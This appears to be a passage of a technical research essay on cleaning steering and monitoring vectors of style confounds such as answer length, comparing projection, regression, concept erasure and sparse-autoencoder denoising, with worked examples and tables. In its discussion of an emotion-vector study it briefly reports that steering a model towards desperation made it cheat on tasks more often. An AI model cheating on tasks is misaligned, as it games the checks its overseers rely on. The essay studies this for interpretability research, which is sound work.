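If the vector already exists, the researcher can remove its component along a style direction. Let $u$ be a style direction scaled to length one, such as the average activation of long answers minus that of short answers that people rated equally wise. The cleaned vector is

$$v' = v - (v \cdot u)\,u$$

The inner product $v \cdot u$ measures how much of $v$ lies along $u$, and the formula subtracts exactly that much. For several style directions, the researcher puts them in the columns of a matrix $B$ and computes

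$$v' = v - B(B^\top B)^{-1}B^\top v$$

The factor in the middle accounts for overlap between the style directions. If the directions for length and formality had a cosine similarity of 0.5, subtracting each component separately would remove their shared part twice.

In the yardstick case, the contaminated vector is $v = 1.15a + 0.8b$, where $a$ is the wisdom direction and $b$ the length direction, both of length one. If they are perpendicular, subtracting the component along $b$ leaves $1.15a$, which is clean. If their cosine is $c$, the result is

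$$v' = 1.15\,(a - c\,b)$$

The cleaned vector now contains negative length, because part of what the formula subtracted belonged to wisdom.

| Cosine of wisdom and length directions | Cosine with wisdom, before | Cosine with wisdom, after | Length added per unit of wisdom when steering, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.82 | 1.00 | +0.70 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.88 | 0.95 | +0.70 | −0.30 |
| 0.6 | 0.93 | 0.80 | +0.70 | −0.60 |

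Projection improves the vector when the cosine is below about 0.43. At 0.3 it still helps, but at 0.6 it removes 36% of the wisdom direction's squared length and leaves the vector further from wisdom than before.

This matters more for steering than for monitoring. For monitoring, the cleaned vector works unless $a$ and $b$ overlap completely. It is perpendicular to $b$, so longer responses no longer get higher readings, though the signal from wisdom is weaker. For steering, the researcher wants $a$ itself, and the cleaned vector would make answers wiser but shorter. It may therefore make sense to keep two versions of a trait vector, one for each use.

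The formula also needs the right $u$. Suppose the researcher builds $u$ from ordinary long and short answers without checking that they are equally wise. With ρ = 0.3, the long answers are also wiser, so $u$ points along $b + 0.3a$. Subtracting $u$ reduces the wisdom coefficient from 1.15 to 0.83 and makes the vector shorten answers, even if $a$ and $b$ are perpendicular.

Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, used this formula to remove one component from a steering vector and measured the effect. They split a difference of means between unsafe and safe responses and found that one component was a tendency to decline requests, which worked against the vector's main effect. Removing that component changed the steered model's behaviour substantially at the earlier of two layers and much less at the later one, so a cleaning step that works at one layer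 may do little at another.

Their method can find components that nobody thought to look for, which a fixed list of style directions can't. But language models described the components and selected which ones to remove. If those models classify polish as part of wisdom, they may leave it in.

### Removing the main components of neutral text

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, used a version of projection that doesn't require naming the confounds. At Anthropic, they extracted vectors for 171 emotions from Claude Sonnet 4.5:

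1. The model wrote short stories in which a character felt a given emotion, with 12 stories on each of 100 topics. The researchers read a random ten stories for each of 30 emotions to check them.
2. They averaged the activations in each story from the 50th token onwards, then averaged over the stories for each emotion and subtracted the mean over all emotions.
3. They recorded activations on emotionally neutral transcripts and found the leading principal components, enough to explain 50% of the variation.
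4. They projected those components out of every emotion vector.

Sofroniew and colleagues added the last step because confounds unrelated to emotion sometimes affected the readings. It smoothed out some token-to-token fluctuation, but the main findings also held without it. They say some confounds from the dataset probably remain. Their results therefore show that the step did no obvious harm, but they don't measure how much contamination it removed.

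Removing the main components of neutral text would be harder to apply to wisdom. A transcript can be free of emotion, but all ordinary advice is wise or unwise to some degree, so its leading components could include wisdom itself. Some style may also lie outside the leading components. Xu and colleagues found that original and altered answers remained mixed together in the components that explained over 80% of the variation in a judge's activations. If target models are similar in this respect, the method would leave much of this kind of style in the vector.

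Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, argues that the extraction method can't separate an emotion from the situation in which it occurs. Stories about desperate characters are also stories about characters who are running out of options, so a vector extracted from them may represent the situation instead of the emotion. Neutral transcripts don't help, because they are unlikely to contain such situations.

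Peiris points out that in the emotion study, steering towards desperation made the model cheat on tasks more often, but its text showed no desperation. Peiris thinks a representation of the situation explains this better than a representation of the emotion. The result isn't decisive, since a model could represent an emotion without expressing it, and Peiris proposes applying emotion vectors and other internal measures to the same episodes to settle the question. The same problem arises for a wisdom vector if every wise answer in the data is also a measured answer to a dilemma.

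### Erasing style from the activations

Instead of cleaning the vector, a researcher can clean the activations before averaging them. The simplest way is to regress them on length and keep the remainder:

$$h_i' = h_i - S_i\,\hat c, \qquad \hat c = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(h, S)}{\mathrm{Var}(S)}$$

Here $S_i$ is the length of response $i$ minus the average length, and $\hat c$ is the average change in the activations per unit of length. In the linear model, the difference of means is then proportional to $a(1-\rho^2)$. Its only component along $b$ is the one $a$ already has, regardless of the judge's style weight or how much the two directions overlap.

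In the yardstick case, the regression lowers the wisdom coefficient from 1.15 to 0.91. The resulting vector is shorter but points straight at wisdom. Regression is better for steering than projecting out $b$ because it uses the length of each response to separate the two effects. It fails as ρ approaches 1. At ρ = 0.9, the coefficient is only 0.19, which sampling noise could easily overwhelm.

Linear concept erasure extends this to text whose style nobody has measured. Xu and colleagues describe such methods, including LEACE, which has an exact formula, as removing a subspace so that a linear classifier can no longer recover a concept from the activations. A more complex classifier could still find traces of the concept. Erasing hedging would also remove justified doubt along with empty qualification.

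### Denoising with sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features chosen from many thousands. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, used one with 131,072 features for Llama-3.1-8B. They ranked the features by how well each separated positive examples from negative ones, amplified the top ones, rebuilt the activations and then computed the difference of means.

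This raised the success rate of steering for all six concepts tested. The gains ranged from 2 percentage points for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) to 16 for political speech. Each test had 50 prompts, so a 2-point gain amounts to one prompt. The researchers also had to search for the number of features and the amount of amplification.

The method is designed for random noise, and it could make a judge's bias worse. If the judge put long answers in the wise group, a feature for length would separate the groups well, and the method would amplify it. People would have to inspect the top features and exclude the stylistic ones, which would again require deciding which style belongs to the trait.

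### Which remedy fits which source

| Source of contamination | Remedy | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| The judge rewards a feature that a program can count | Balance the sorted groups, or regress the feature out of the activations | Features that nobody counted |
| The judge rewards something that nobody can name, such as familiar prose | Correct the labels with a random human sample | Human preferences, and style that comes with the trait |
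| The judge is impressed by false citations | Warn it about them | Other biases, and possible overcorrection |
| The contrast prompts produce different styles | Ask for the same length and tone in both, then balance or regress | Differences in style that nobody measured |
| Different models wrote the two groups | Compare answers only within each author | Any bias within one author's answers |
| The vector contains a known style, and the original responses are gone | Project out the style direction | Too little style when steering, if the directions overlap |
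| The judge's scores contain random error | Average more responses | Any systematic bias |
| The confound accompanies the trait in every example | Collect new responses in which they occur separately | Confounds that the new responses still share |

If a researcher needs both label correction and balancing, the correction should come first, because new labels change which responses are in each group. The last row needs new data because no calculation on the old responses can separate two things that always occur together. For wisdom, that means collecting blunt answers that are wise and measured answers that are foolish.
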